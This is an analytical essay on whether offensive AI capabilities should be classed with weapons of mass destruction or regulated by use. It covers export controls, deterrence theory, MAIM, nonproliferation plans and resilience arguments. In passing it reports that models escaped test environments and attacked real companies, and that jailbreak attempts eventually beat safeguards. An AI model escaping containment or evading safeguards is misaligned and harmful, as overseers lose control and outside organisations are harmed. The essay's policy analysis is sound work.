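# Arms control and deterrence frameworks applied to offensive AI capabilities

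## The basic terms of weapons classification, deterrence and arms control

Offensive AI capability is what an AI system can do, alone or in a user's hands, to attack computers or to help people make or use weapons. States already sort dangerous technology into classes: weapons of mass destruction (WMD), which most states have renounced; conventional arms, which nearly all states hold; and civilian goods with military uses, which companies may export under licence. Offensive AI capability may fit one of these classes or none, and the choice would affect deterrence, the temptation to strike first and the prospects for restraint between rivals. The question became practical in June 2026, when the US Commerce Department ordered the AI company Anthropic to obtain a licence before exporting its Mythos and Fable models. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (Mondaq,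 2026) describes the order as unprecedented. *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026) reports that the department lifted the requirement on 30 June.

Strategists developed most of the vocabulary in this debate for nuclear weapons, which governments built in large plants and nobody has used in war since 1945. A large part of the dispute is over how much of this vocabulary applies to software.

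### Four things a state could classify

The term "AI" is too vague for a licensing officer to apply. A government that wants to restrain offensive AI capability has to control something more specific, and it has four options: the chips that companies use to train and run models, the model weights, the capability that testers find in a finished model, and how people use the model.

Chips are the easiest to count because they are physical and few firms make the advanced ones. Rented computing power weakens that advantage, because a customer in one country can run a model on chips in another. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls for the US Commerce Department, announced a rule against this workaround in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). The rule took effect on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's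 *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Chips already installed abroad can come under the same requirement if the data centre changes its customers, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains. But a chip has no offensive capability of its own. The same hardware can model proteins, write advertising or search for software flaws, so chip controls limit how much AI a country can train or run, but not what the AI is used for.

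Model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, are closer to the danger, because whoever copies the file has the model. In January 2025 the Commerce Department created the first US export control on them. It covered models whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations, a threshold that Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* describes as a proxy for capability. The department exempted open-weight models, which anyone may download. It also exempted closed models weaker than the best open ones, even above the threshold, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. These exemptions make sense, since requiring a licence for something freely available protects nobody. But they also meant that the control would have covered fewer models every time somebody published a stronger open one, however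 dangerous that model was. The department never enforced the control, and it rescinded the whole regulation in the November 2026 chip rule.

A state could instead classify models by capability, controlling any that pass a certain test, for example of finding and exploiting unknown flaws. This directly targets what people fear, but capability is the least stable of the four objects because a test result depends on how hard the testers try, which tools they give the model and whether the developer's safeguards are switched on. A legal analysis on Mondaq presents a capability control as one possible reading of the June order. On that reading, the Commerce Department meant to control the models' offensive output and did not claim authority over AI models in general.

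The last candidate is use, which criminal law already targets. It punishes a person who uses a model to attack a hospital, without restricting the model itself. But the law acts only after someone has attacked or at least begun to plan, and a state worried about a single catastrophic attack wants to intervene earlier. A state can also combine objects of control. The November rule covers chips, but whether it applies depends on who will use them.

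### Two definitions of a weapon of mass destruction

The international definition of weapons of mass destruction dates from 1948, when the UN's Commission for Conventional Armaments specified which weapons fell outside its remit. It listed atomic explosive weapons, radioactive material weapons, lethal chemical and biological weapons, and any future weapon with "characteristics comparable in destructive effect" to an atomic bomb or anything else on the list. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs quoted the full text in *New weapons of mass destruction; radiological weapons* (1990).

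This last clause is the one that matters for AI. It requires that the new technology be a weapon and that its destructive effect be comparable to that of a weapon already listed. The second condition is loose because it allows comparison with either an atomic bomb, which can destroy a city, or a chemical attack, which may kill a few dozen people. Someone who wants to include a new technology in the class will therefore compare it with a chemical attack, while an opponent will compare it with the bombing of Hiroshima.

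The first condition, that the thing be a weapon, might have been left out. TIME's *Armaments*, a short report on the commission's discussions, records a different proposal by Franklin A. Lindsay, a US adviser. He wanted to cover "any instrument or invention" that could kill and destroy as widely as a natural disaster such as plague, flood, famine or earthquake. Under Lindsay's wording, an AI model that could help to start an epidemic could arguably be included, whatever its makers intended. The commission's wording makes inclusion much harder, because somebody first has to show that a general-purpose program is a weapon.

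US criminal law uses the same phrase for something else. In the U.S. Code's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, section 2332a, Congress gave the term four parts:

- any "destructive device" as federal firearms law defines it, which takes in ordinary bombs and grenades;
- any weapon meant to kill or seriously injure through toxic chemicals;
- any weapon involving a biological agent, a toxin or a vector (a carrier of disease);
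- any weapon designed to release radiation at a level dangerous to human life.

None of these parts sets a minimum number of deaths. A hand grenade is a weapon of mass destruction under section 2332a, though it plainly isn't one under the 1948 definition. The American text is narrower in another way, because it has no clause for future weapons. Congress has updated it by amendment, replacing "poison gas" with the present chemical wording in 1996 and "disease organism" with the present biological wording in 2002. Congress would likewise have to amend the list to add any form of software.

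The two texts also have different purposes. The commission was classifying the arsenals of states, while Section 2332a applies to a person who uses such a weapon "without lawful authority", or who threatens, attempts or conspires to do so. The penalty runs up to life imprisonment, or death if somebody dies. If a man makes a pathogen with the help of an AI model and releases it, then on the face of the statute the pathogen is the weapon, the man is the offender, and the model is neither. So a claim that an AI system "is a WMD" could mean that it belongs in the same class as the atomic bomb, or only that prosecutors should have a severe charge available, and people may accept the second claim but reject the first.

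### Conventional arms and dual-use items

Treaty limits on a weapon depend heavily on its class. Parties to the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention and the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention gave up possession of those weapons altogether. The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises five nuclear-armed states and bars its other members from acquiring nuclear weapons. States may own conventional arms such as tanks, missiles and rifles, but treaties restrict particular types or sales. The 1997 Ottawa convention bans anti-personnel mines among its members, and the 2013 Arms Trade Treaty sets conditions on transfers.

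A dual-use item is a good, program or piece of knowledge with both civilian and military uses. Trade in such items is lawful by default, but governments can restrict it. In the United States, the Commerce Department keeps a Commerce Control List and may require a licence to export a listed item, re-export it from one foreign country to another, or transfer it within a foreign country. GAO, Congress's auditor, describes this system in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026). Licensing officials don't have to decide whether an item is a weapon. They can consider it together with its destination and user, so they may approve a machine for one buyer and refuse the same machine to another.

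The US export controls described above, on chips, weights and Anthropic's models, all belong to this last class. American officials have at times treated AI as very dangerous, but they have used the legal tools of dual-use trade to control it.

### Deterrence, and what a threat needs

Classification concerns what people may hold or sell, while deterrence concerns what they choose to do with it. The economist and cold-war strategist Thomas Schelling described deterrence as preventing an action through fear of the consequences. *Paradigms and Challenges for Deterrence in Cyberspace* (Uribe, Apolis and colleagues, 2019), a study from the US nuclear-weapons laboratory Sandia, uses a wider definition, in which an adversary holds back because it believes that the costs of acting exceed the benefits. The two main ways to produce that belief are deterrence by punishment, which threatens costs in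 return, and deterrence by denial, which makes the act unlikely to succeed or makes success worth less, for example through better defences or systems that recover quickly.

A crude formula helps to keep the parts separate. Suppose an attacker sees a chance $p$ of a success worth $B$, and a chance $q$ of a penalty that would cost it $C$. If it holds back, it ends up with $R$. It attacks if

$$pB - qC > R$$

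(A fuller version would also subtract the cost of mounting the attack, which good defences raise.) With the invented values $p = 0.5$, $B = 100$, $q = 0.1$, $C = 400$ and $R = 0$, the left side is 10, so the attack goes ahead. Halving the chance of success lowers the left side to −15, and doubling the chance of punishment lowers it to −30, so either change deters the attack. All of these quantities are the attacker's own estimates, though, so even superb defences don't deter an attacker who doesn't know about them.

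Punishment deters only if a potential attacker knows which acts will bring it. In cyberspace, that threshold is unclear. Uribe and colleagues ask whether a cyberattack that causes one death counts as an armed attack, and they report no settled answer. Governments sometimes leave a threshold vague on purpose, because a precise one would let an adversary know exactly how far it can go.

The threat must also be credible, which requires both the means to hurt the attacker and a plausible willingness to use them. Uribe and colleagues write that the United States has difficulty making such threats credible because it depends on digital systems more than most or all of its likely adversaries do. It therefore has more to lose from a long exchange of cyberattacks, and its adversaries know this.

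Attribution means establishing who carried out an attack. This can involve identifying a machine, its owner, its operator or its location, but even all four together do not settle who was responsible. The victim also has to judge whether the attacker intended the effects, and may have to prove the case to allies. In the formula, poor attribution lowers $q$, and a more severe penalty does little to deter an attacker who expects to stay anonymous. Denial does not depend on attribution, because a patched system keeps out an intruder even if nobody identifies them.

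The last requirement, assurance, is easy to forget. An attacker holds back only if it believes restraint will spare it the penalty. In the example with doubled punishment, attacking is worth −30 and restraint is worth 0. If the attacker comes to believe that the penalty is equally likely whatever it does, the value of restraint falls to −80, so attacking becomes the better choice and the threat no longer deters. Similarly, a government that expects a rival to sanction or sabotage it regardless of what it does has no reason to hold back.

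Uribe and colleagues argue that punishment works best against the gravest attacks, because few actors can mount them and this makes attribution easier. Against the many lesser attacks, they expect more from denial and from two other mechanisms taken from the political scientist Joseph Nye: entanglement, where an attack would also harm the attacker's own interests, and norms, where it would damage the attacker's reputation. Their argument depends on few people being able to carry out severe attacks. They admit that nobody knows the exact relation between an attack's severity and the number of actors capable of it, and that this relation keeps changing. An AI system that gave many more people the means for a severe attack would weaken punishment against the attacks where they expect it to work best.

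### Mutual assured destruction, pre-emption and prevention

In nuclear strategy, an attacker may be able to destroy the defender's means of retaliation. If a surprise strike could wipe out the defender's missiles on the ground, $q$ would drop towards zero and the threat of retaliation would be empty. A second-strike capability addresses this problem by letting a state retaliate after absorbing a first strike, for instance with missiles on submarines that the enemy cannot find. When both sides have this capability, neither can escape destruction by shooting first, a condition called mutual assured destruction. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) traces the change in US policy. The United States first tried to keep its numerical lead over the Soviet Union. As that lead narrowed, planners turned to secure retaliation and, from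 the early 1960s, to the view that neither state could win a nuclear war and so neither should start one.

Mutual deterrence requires both countries to stay vulnerable. A very good missile defence would upset it, because the defended side could strike and then shoot down the missiles fired in retaliation. Even a wholly defensive programme can therefore frighten a rival.

Fear of this kind leads to two sorts of first strike, and the difference matters a great deal for AI. A state launches a pre-emptive attack when it believes an enemy attack is imminent. In the formula, restraint has become terrible because holding back means being hit first. A state launches a preventive attack when it faces no imminent attack but wants to stop a rival from gaining a new capability. The usual textbook example of pre-emption is Israel's 1967 strike on Egyptian airfields, though historians still argue about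 how imminent the danger was. The usual example of prevention is Israel's 1981 bombing of an unfinished Iraqi reactor. International lawyers have been much less willing to excuse prevention, which requires only a forecast rather than evidence that an attack is coming.

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is a proposed regime in which states would threaten to sabotage any rival's bid for AI dominance. It is named after mutual assured destruction, under which a state retaliates after an attack, but the two differ in what triggers a response. Fujimoto and Benz rightly describe MAIM's sabotage as preventive, because a state would act against a project before the project had harmed anyone.

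### Arms control and nonproliferation

Schelling and the political scientist Morton Halperin gave the classic account of arms control in *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961). They saw it as military cooperation between potential enemies, meant to make war less likely, limit the damage if it comes and reduce the cost of preparing for it. They reasoned that war is not a zero-sum game, because even bitter rivals can both lose from a war that neither wanted. Each may therefore gain from a limit that binds both.

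Arms control differs from disarmament and may leave very large arsenals in place. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 restricted missile defences because a second strike depends on missiles getting through. Later agreements removed a class of intermediate-range missiles and cut the number of long-range ones. New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian strategic warheads, expired in February 2026. Confidence-building measures are a weaker tool, in which states share information or notify each other of their activities without accepting any limits.

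Nonproliferation means keeping a capability from spreading to further states or groups. It can accompany arms control, as when the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated on the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but a supplier can pursue it alone. The US chip rule needs no Chinese consent and offers China nothing in return, so it is a policy of denial towards a rival rather than arms control, which requires cooperation between rivals.

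Either policy is hard to apply to AI. Fujimoto and Benz cite three reasons from Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison: private companies lead the development of AI, whereas governments led the development of nuclear weapons; AI is digital and needs no comparable physical plant; and it changes faster than diplomats can negotiate. The second reason is somewhat overstated, because the largest models need a lot of hardware, but it holds for a finished model, which can be stored in a file. Fujimoto and Benz concede that it may be too early for AI arms control and suggest confidence-building measures as an option in the meantime.

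Five positions on offensive AI capability draw on these ideas.

| Position | In one line |
|---|---|
| Class it with WMD | The most dangerous capabilities belong with nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and call for similar restrictions. |
| Regulate uses | AI is a general-purpose technology, so the law should reach harmful acts and applications and leave the model alone. |
| Threaten sabotage | States can deter a rival's bid for AI dominance by threatening to disable the project. |
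| Compete continuously | Threats of retaliation do not stop attacks below the level of armed conflict, so states should contest their adversaries all the time. |
| Agree limits | Rival states should accept limits that bind all of them and that each can check. |

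## The case for classing dangerous AI capabilities with weapons of mass destruction

The most defensible version of this view classes only a few AI capabilities with weapons of mass destruction, mainly helping somebody make a biological or chemical weapon and mounting cyberattacks that could cut off a country's power or water. Few people who make the comparison want to include all AI. Under this version, a model might be an ingredient of a weapon without being a weapon itself. Its supporters make four arguments, and any one could fail without refuting the others.

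### Comparable effect

One argument applies the 1948 UN definition directly:

1. The definition covers any future weapon comparable in destructive effect to those it lists.
2. Some AI capabilities, turned into weapons, could have such an effect.
3. Therefore those capabilities belong in the class.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) gives examples for the second premise. It describes a hypothetical AI-enabled cyberweapon that could suddenly destroy a state's critical infrastructure, and notes that some electrical equipment takes years to replace. It calls this weapon "subnuclear" because the victim could still retaliate with nuclear weapons. But an attack needn't match Hiroshima to satisfy the UN text. The cult Aum Shinrikyo killed 13 people and injured over 5,000 when it released sarin, a chemical weapon, in the Tokyo subway in 1995. A blackout lasting months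 would probably kill more people than that, but it is difficult to show that an AI system could cause one.

Defence writers were arguing for classing cyberweapons with weapons of mass destruction long before AI could write working code. In 2004 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff used the phrase "Weapons of Mass Destruction or Effect" in a footnote to the National Military Strategy. Hatch, a US Air Force officer, explains in *Defining a Class of Offensive Destructive Cyber Weapons* that the new term depended on a weapon's effects, so disruption could count as well as physical destruction. Hatch examines the merits of a narrower class, limited to cyberweapons that are both offensive and destructive.

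A 2008 report from the Hoover Institution classed malware and botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers, as "electronic Weapons of Mass Destruction". *eWMDs* (2008), a blog post about the report, objects that computer technology does harm in a different way from bombs, germs and toxic chemicals. The objection seems right for most botnets, which usually send spam or take websites offline.

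In *Weapons of Mass Destruction*, the physicist Richard Garwin (2018) used a stricter criterion, requiring a single agent that can kill a lot of people. He mentioned thresholds of 50,000 and half a million deaths but called them arbitrary. He counted nuclear, biological and cyber weapons, but not chemical weapons. No known cyberattack has killed anything like 50,000 people, so Garwin must have been judging what cyberweapons could do in future.

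The US military's own specialists disagreed with these proposals. *Cyber Threats and Weapons of Mass Destruction* (INSS, 2021) presents the view of the WMD centre at the National Defense University, which found that classing cyber threats as WMD was neither warranted nor advantageous for the United States "at this time". That qualifier leaves room to revise the judgment, and a supporter could argue that AI has since given a reason to do so. In 2021 a severe attack on infrastructure still needed a skilled team, usually working for a state.

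### A model as a precursor

A different argument works even if a general-purpose program is not a weapon:

1. Governments restrict the ingredients of WMD as well as the weapons, including ingredients with ordinary civilian uses.
2. For biological and chemical weapons, expertise is one of the scarcest ingredients.
3. Some AI models can supply that expertise to people who lack it.
4. Therefore governments should restrict those models as they restrict other ingredients.

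I find no equally strong argument for cyberweapons, where the model may carry out the attack itself.

The Chemical Weapons Convention already allows factories to make listed chemicals in bulk for plastics or pesticides, provided that governments declare the plants and let inspectors in. On this argument, a dangerous model would fall under the dual-use controls associated with WMD.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave the fullest defence of the third premise in *The Adolescence of Technology*, a 20,000-word warning published in January 2026 (Kahn, 2026). He argued that published facts leave out much of the practical know-how, in reply to sceptics who said anyone could find the same information on Google. A model, he wrote, can correct a novice's mistakes over weeks or months, much as technical support helps a customer fix a computer. He reported that by mid-2025 Anthropic's measurements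 showed models perhaps doubling or tripling the likelihood of success in several relevant areas. He also thought that models without safeguards were close to being able to guide someone with a science degree, but no training in biology, through the whole process. This evidence comes from a developer's tests of its own products, and success in those tests does not show that a user could produce a working weapon.

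A thief who copies a model can use it indefinitely and pass it on, whereas a drum of precursor chemicals runs out. This difference makes a model leak more serious and much harder to reverse.

### Stigma

Supporters also hope that the label itself would change behaviour:

1. Governments regard the use of WMD as disgraceful, and this restrains some of them even where nobody can inspect or punish.
2. Outsiders cannot easily inspect offensive AI capabilities.
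3. A WMD label would extend the disgrace to those capabilities.
4. Therefore the label would produce restraint that inspection cannot.

The history of biological weapons offers some support, since stigma was enough to get the Soviet Union to sign a ban, though not to end its weapons programme. In November 1969 President Nixon renounced biological weapons for the United States without waiting for a treaty. Garwin recalls that critics accused Nixon of giving up his leverage over the Soviet Union, yet it soon signed. But he adds that the Soviet government apparently doubted American sincerity and continued its own programme for years.

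The third premise is the doubtful one. People hated poison and plague long before diplomats had a name for the class, so the label may have followed the revulsion. The same revulsion would be harder to create toward a program that millions of people use for ordinary tasks like writing emails.

### Small groups that retaliation cannot deter

The last argument turns on who might attack:

1. A threat of retaliation works only on attackers who expect the victim to find them and who have something to lose.
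2. Some small groups and individuals meet neither condition.
3. AI could give them means of attack that only states used to have.
4. Therefore governments have to keep those means out of their hands, as they do with WMD.

In the earlier formula, these attackers have a low $q$, a low $C$ or both. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that threats can influence a superpower's intentions, but they consider "rogue actors" too unpredictable to deter and would limit their capabilities instead. According to the Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, leading developers and the British and American government testing institutes now treat a major AI-enabled cyber, biological or chemical attack by terrorists as a credible concern.

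Amodei thinks the best objection is that the people able to carry out such an attack may not want to. Disturbed people may lack the patience for months of laboratory work, and a pathogen may infect the person who releases it. He replies that motives change, that the September 11 hijackers prepared for a long time, and that even a rare motive could lead to an attack if it appeared once.

Some invented numbers show the force of that reply. Suppose that $n$ people have the means, and that each independently has a chance $a$ of carrying out a successful attack in a given year. The chance of at least one attack that year is

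$$1 - (1 - a)^n$$

If a million people have the means ($n$) and each has a one in ten million chance of using them in a given year ($a$), the chance that at least one does so is about 10% a year, or 63% over a decade. If only 10,000 people have the means, the chance over a decade falls to about 1%. Nobody knows the real value of $a$, and it may be far smaller. But a government may be able to reduce $n$, which is the purpose of nonproliferation, whereas it can do little about rare motives.

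### The nonproliferation plan in *Superintelligence Strategy*

Hendrycks and colleagues turn these arguments into a detailed plan. They rely mainly on deterrence through MAIM (the threat of sabotage) to restrain rival states, and aim nonproliferation mainly at terrorists. Their nonproliferation measures are to control chips, secure model weights, and build safeguards into the models that the public uses.

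"Superintelligence Strategy" proposes to "treat advanced AI chips like we treat enriched uranium". Both are hard to make, and just as more fissile material can give a bomb a larger yield, more compute generally gives a stronger model. The paper cites a correlation of over 95% between the compute behind a model and its scores on standard benchmarks. Under its proposal, sellers of high-end chips would need a licence that names the chips, the recipient and any planned transfer. Inspectors would use tamper-evident cameras to help check the declared stock against what is actually in the data centre, and would verify the disposal of obsolete chips.

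Chips have an advantage over uranium because manufacturers can build controls into them. A chip can use signal delays to estimate its position to within tens or hundreds of kilometres, which is usually enough to identify the country. It could then shut down if smuggled abroad. It could also require regular authorisation to keep working, or block connections to unapproved chips. Hendrycks and colleagues expect these features to reduce smuggling but not end it.

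The uranium comparison fits training a model much better than using one. Every new bomb needs its own fissile material, whereas a developer trains a model once and anyone with the weights can then run it on far fewer chips. A terrorist group doesn't need a giant data centre if it can obtain a model someone else has trained.

This is why the plan also covers model weights. Their closer nuclear parallel is a secret bomb design, since both are information that can be copied without removing the original. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend strict limits on which employees can reach the weights, better vetting of staff, and government warnings to companies about hackers' tactics. They do not try to keep the weights from the most capable states, arguing that this would take years and drive out foreign researchers, including the Chinese nationals who make up a double-digit percentage of researchers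 at most American AI companies. They worry more about publication, which would give terrorists the model permanently.

They therefore propose an international ban on releasing the weights of any model as capable as an expert virologist, citing the Biological Weapons Convention as a precedent. The threshold needs more work. They report that some models without safeguards already outperformed experts on many virology benchmarks in 2025. A model could meet the threshold on benchmark scores even if it were of little use in a laboratory, so negotiators would have to agree on a better test.

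For models that the public can use, advocates of classing dangerous AI capabilities with weapons of mass destruction draw on industrial safety as much as on weapons control. Nuclear plants have emergency cooling and operate under strict liability, and companies that synthesise DNA screen orders for known pathogens. The AI equivalents include training a model to refuse dangerous requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, and checking customers' identities so that a genuine virologist can get fuller access. Governments would test these safeguards, partly because much of the relevant knowledge about weapons is classified. Some systems have withstood tens of thousands of attempts to get round their safeguards before one succeeded, but a determined attacker needs only one success, so the plan relies on several layers of defence.

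Hendrycks and colleagues depart from the nuclear model on licensing. A company needs a licence to run a reactor, but they would not require one for an AI model, because good practice changes every year and most agencies lack the expertise to keep up. They would instead presume a developer partly responsible if somebody used its model to cause significant harm, such as helping to make a WMD. Liability gives a company a reason to take care, but it does little about a disaster larger than the company could pay for.

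### What industry leaders have drawn from the nuclear comparison

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June 2026 essay, Amodei says that AI is for now best compared to cars, aeroplanes or drugs. He wants qualified third parties to test the largest models for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block the release of a model that failed. He adds that the most powerful systems may, perhaps "relatively soon", look more like "weaponizable nuclear materials" and need stricter rules, which he does not specify.

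Amodei already compares AI with nuclear weapons when he discusses relations between states, and he concludes that democracies should share chips among themselves and deny them to adversaries. The Irish Times (2026) reports that he likened selling advanced chips to China to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. Hendrycks and colleagues also want to stop chip smuggling to China, but they hope that China will guard its own chips as carefully as the United States wants Russia to guard its uranium. The same comparison can therefore support refusing to sell chips to China or working with it to keep chips from terrorists. The choice of analogy is also a poor guide to how strict a policy will be. Amodei uses an aeroplane analogy and would let the government block a model's release, while Hendrycks and colleagues prefer the WMD analogy and would rely largely on liability.

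In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and his colleagues Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever proposed a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear programmes. The new body would inspect the most advanced AI projects, require audits and restrict deployment. Companies could develop models below a high capability threshold without this oversight.

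Ivo Daalder, a former US ambassador to NATO, goes furthest, arguing in *We Don't Let Companies Own Nuclear Weapons. Why AI?* that governments should own and control AI as they do the most dangerous nuclear technology. He suggests that the European Union buy Anthropic. He relies on Amodei's remark about nuclear materials, although Amodei was describing a possible later stage. Daalder's precedent is also less clear than his title suggests, because private companies own nuclear power stations, under licence and inspection. If AI resembles civilian nuclear power more than it resembles warheads, his argument supports licensing rather than public ownership.

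### What supporters would put in the class

Most supporters would set a threshold and control only the capabilities above it. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American policy proposal, would for example have federal agencies and the national laboratories define hazard levels for AI, modelled on the categories for nuclear facilities and the biosafety levels for laboratories. The levels would cover WMD, cyberattacks and loss of control, and each would require its own safeguards. A capability threshold suits the precursor and small-group arguments, which concern what a model would enable its users to do. It also exempts most models, but only if testers can measure the capability reliably.

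Daalder, for a different reason, would control the whole technology. He cites the disclosures by Anthropic and OpenAI in July 2026 that their models had escaped from test environments and attacked real companies. If a model can do serious damage without a malicious user, controls on users and particular applications are not enough. But controls on the whole technology would also apply to medical research and ordinary programming.

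Hatch's class would cover only cyberweapons built to destroy. It fits the 1948 definition best, since it doesn't require treating a general-purpose model as a weapon. But it would do little about the small groups that worry Hendrycks and colleagues, because such a model would remain available until somebody turned it into a weapon.

### The assumptions behind the case

All these versions assume that AI greatly increases what an attacker can achieve, which is still disputed for biology. The Straits Times' *How runaway AI agents could pose an existential threat to humanity* cites a 2025 report by the research organisation RAND, which found that turning a model's advice into a working weapon still takes specialist expertise and laboratory skill. Models have improved since then, so the finding doesn't settle the question for 2026, but supporters have to show that AI now reduces the need for that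 expertise and skill.

The case also depends on attackers gaining more than defenders. Hendrycks and colleagues would let a dual-use technology spread freely if it favoured defence, and would restrict it if it favoured offence and could cause a catastrophe. They would restrict AI capabilities in both biology and attacks on infrastructure, since vaccines take time to develop and many industrial systems go unpatched for years. Amodei agrees about biology but is more hopeful about cyberattacks, which he considers much less likely to kill as many people and easier to defend against with enough investment. If he is right, the case for classing AI capabilities with WMD is considerably weaker for hacking than for pathogens, and restricting a model that finds software flaws could leave defenders worse off.

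Any restriction also needs something that governments can control. In *Cybersecurity and Cyber Weapons*, Wilson asked whether nuclear nonproliferation methods could work for malicious code, and the same doubt applies to model weights. Nuclear inspectors can look for enrichment plants and account for uranium. The AI plan depends on the most capable models staying with a few companies long enough for governments to keep them from terrorists.

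Finally, Gibbons (2026) argues in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that the nuclear comparison itself is misdirecting AI policy. Her criticism matters most for proposals such as Daalder's, which take their remedy from nuclear history. It matters less for the argument that a model can serve as a precursor, because that argument depends on how much the model helps somebody make a biological or chemical weapon, not on whether AI resembles the atomic bomb.

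## The case for regulating uses instead of calling AI a weapon

Opponents of a WMD label usually start by claiming that AI is a general-purpose technology, one with uses across almost the whole economy, like electricity or the internal combustion engine. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* argues that this makes AI too different from nuclear technology to base policy on the comparison. On this view, governments should regulate what people do with AI in particular settings, such as running a power grid or guiding a weapon, rather than the underlying model.

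Supporters of this position can accept that AI is dangerous. Electricity kills people every year, and governments respond with wiring codes, appliance standards and laws against sabotage rather than restricting electricity itself, because nearly everyone uses it for something useful and the danger depends on what they connect it to. Gibbons makes the related point that a nuclear launch kills people directly, whereas the harm from a released AI model comes later, when somebody uses it maliciously. A rule aimed at that later stage can punish the attacker or require the target to protect itself.

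A ban on AI would also be very hard to define. Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, compare a ban on all military AI to a pledge by 19th-century states not to use any industrial technology in war. It would have been unclear whether such a pledge stopped civilian railways from carrying troops. "AI" is an even vaguer term than "industrial technology", and many military uses of AI are mundane, such as predicting when equipment will need maintenance.

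Some governments already regulate AI largely by use. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) contrasts proposals modelled on nuclear governance with the European Union's AI Act, which borrows from product safety law. The Act mostly sorts AI systems by purpose, though it also places duties on the largest general-purpose models regardless of how they are used.

### Five differences from nuclear weapons

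A 2026 essay in *Foreign Affairs*, which Minval published in Russian, points out that the private companies leading AI development have strong commercial motives. A treaty between governments would therefore achieve little until each had authority over its own companies. LaRoche and Panda (2026), in *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, accordingly put governing AI at home ahead of international frameworks. But domestic law can regulate more than uses. Gibbons finds the nuclear comparison helpful in one respect, because an American president can order a nuclear launch alone and the head of an AI company can likewise make a decision that may eventually harm millions of people. A law meant to address that concentration of power has to constrain the company's decision to release a model as well as what its customers do.

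People can also copy, transfer and adapt a model, as Digi24's *Bomba atomică nu este un model pentru guvernarea IA*, a Romanian account of the same essay, notes. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, which Lamberth and Scharre adapted from their longer study, reports that open equivalents of the text generator GPT-3 and the image generator DALL·E appeared 14 and 15 months after the originals. Meta tried to limit access to its LLaMA model, but somebody leaked it on a public message board. Once a dangerous model is publicly available, a rule about who may hold it does very little, but a law against attacking hospitals and a patched hospital network both work as well as before.

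That favours regulating uses. But if nobody can take back a released model, checks before release also become more valuable. The choice depends on how long a restriction would delay the spread and what people would do in that time. A fourteen-month delay is long enough to fix a lot of software but too short to rebuild a country's electrical grid.

Civilian value raises the price of any restriction. A country that gives up nuclear weapons loses nothing that its hospitals or banks need, but a country that blocks a general-purpose model imposes a cost on every legitimate user. Suppose that a fraction $m$ of users are malicious, that each legitimate user gains $b$ from access, and that denying access to a malicious user prevents an expected harm of $h$. Blocking the model for everybody is worthwhile only if

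$$mh > (1 - m)b$$

As an invented example, if one user in a million is malicious and the others each gain \$100 a year, $h$ has to exceed about \$100 million a year to justify blocking the model. Ordinary fraud falls far short of that, so blocking the model to prevent it would lose far more than it saved. But if access gives a malicious user a one in 10,000 chance each year of causing a pandemic that costs \$10 trillion, the expected harm is \$1 billion a year, ten times the threshold. Civilian value is therefore a strong argument against restricting models to prevent ordinary crime, and a much weaker one where a catastrophe is possible. Most supporters of a WMD class would also restrict much less than a whole model. If a company refuses only a narrow set of questions about pathogens, only a few researchers lose out, so the threshold is far lower.

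There is also no single observable test for whether a weapon uses AI, and a missile with sophisticated software may look just like one without it. Lamberth and Scharre add that a state could pass an inspection and update its software as soon as the inspectors left. They suggest regulating things that other states can see, such as a weapon's size, payload or behaviour. Monitoring chips is another way to address the problem. Their proposal supports the case for regulating uses, but only when the use is visible. Other captains can see an autonomous ship steering dangerously, but a rival probably could not observe what AI does inside a nuclear command system, and nobody sees a criminal preparing an attack at home.

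The remaining difference is that AI has defensive uses. A model that finds flaws in software can help the software's owner fix them before an attacker arrives, and withdrawing the model from everyone would also take it from defenders, such as the people who maintain hospital networks. A regulator who accepts this would try to get the model to defenders early, a policy that would make little sense for a weapon of mass destruction. Defenders would still have to patch the flaws the model finds, because a flaw remains just as dangerous until it is patched.

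### Resilience instead of nonproliferation

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor develop the point about defence into a general policy in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did, because organisations adopt new technology slowly even when it improves fast. They favour resilience, which means preparing society to limit damage from harms it cannot fully predict and to recover quickly. They oppose nonproliferation measures such as licences or a ban on releasing model weights.

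Their best example is phishing, in which a criminal sends a deceptive email to steal information such as a password. A model asked for a persuasive email cannot tell whether the user is a criminal or a marketing department. If its developer trains it to refuse, honest customers lose a useful service, and if not, the criminal gets his email. But the email provider can scan the message for suspicious links, and the browser can warn the person who clicks on one. These defences work whether a person or an AI model wrote the email.

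Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar argument about hacking. Defenders have long used automated tools to find flaws in programs. Attackers can use the same tools, but a software company can run them before it releases the program.

They also argue that nonproliferation makes society more fragile. It works only while every holder keeps the model secure, so a single leak can undo it. It also concentrates AI in a few companies, so a flaw in one company's model could affect everyone who relies on it. If a model does leak, defenders who have never had access to one like it will be badly prepared.

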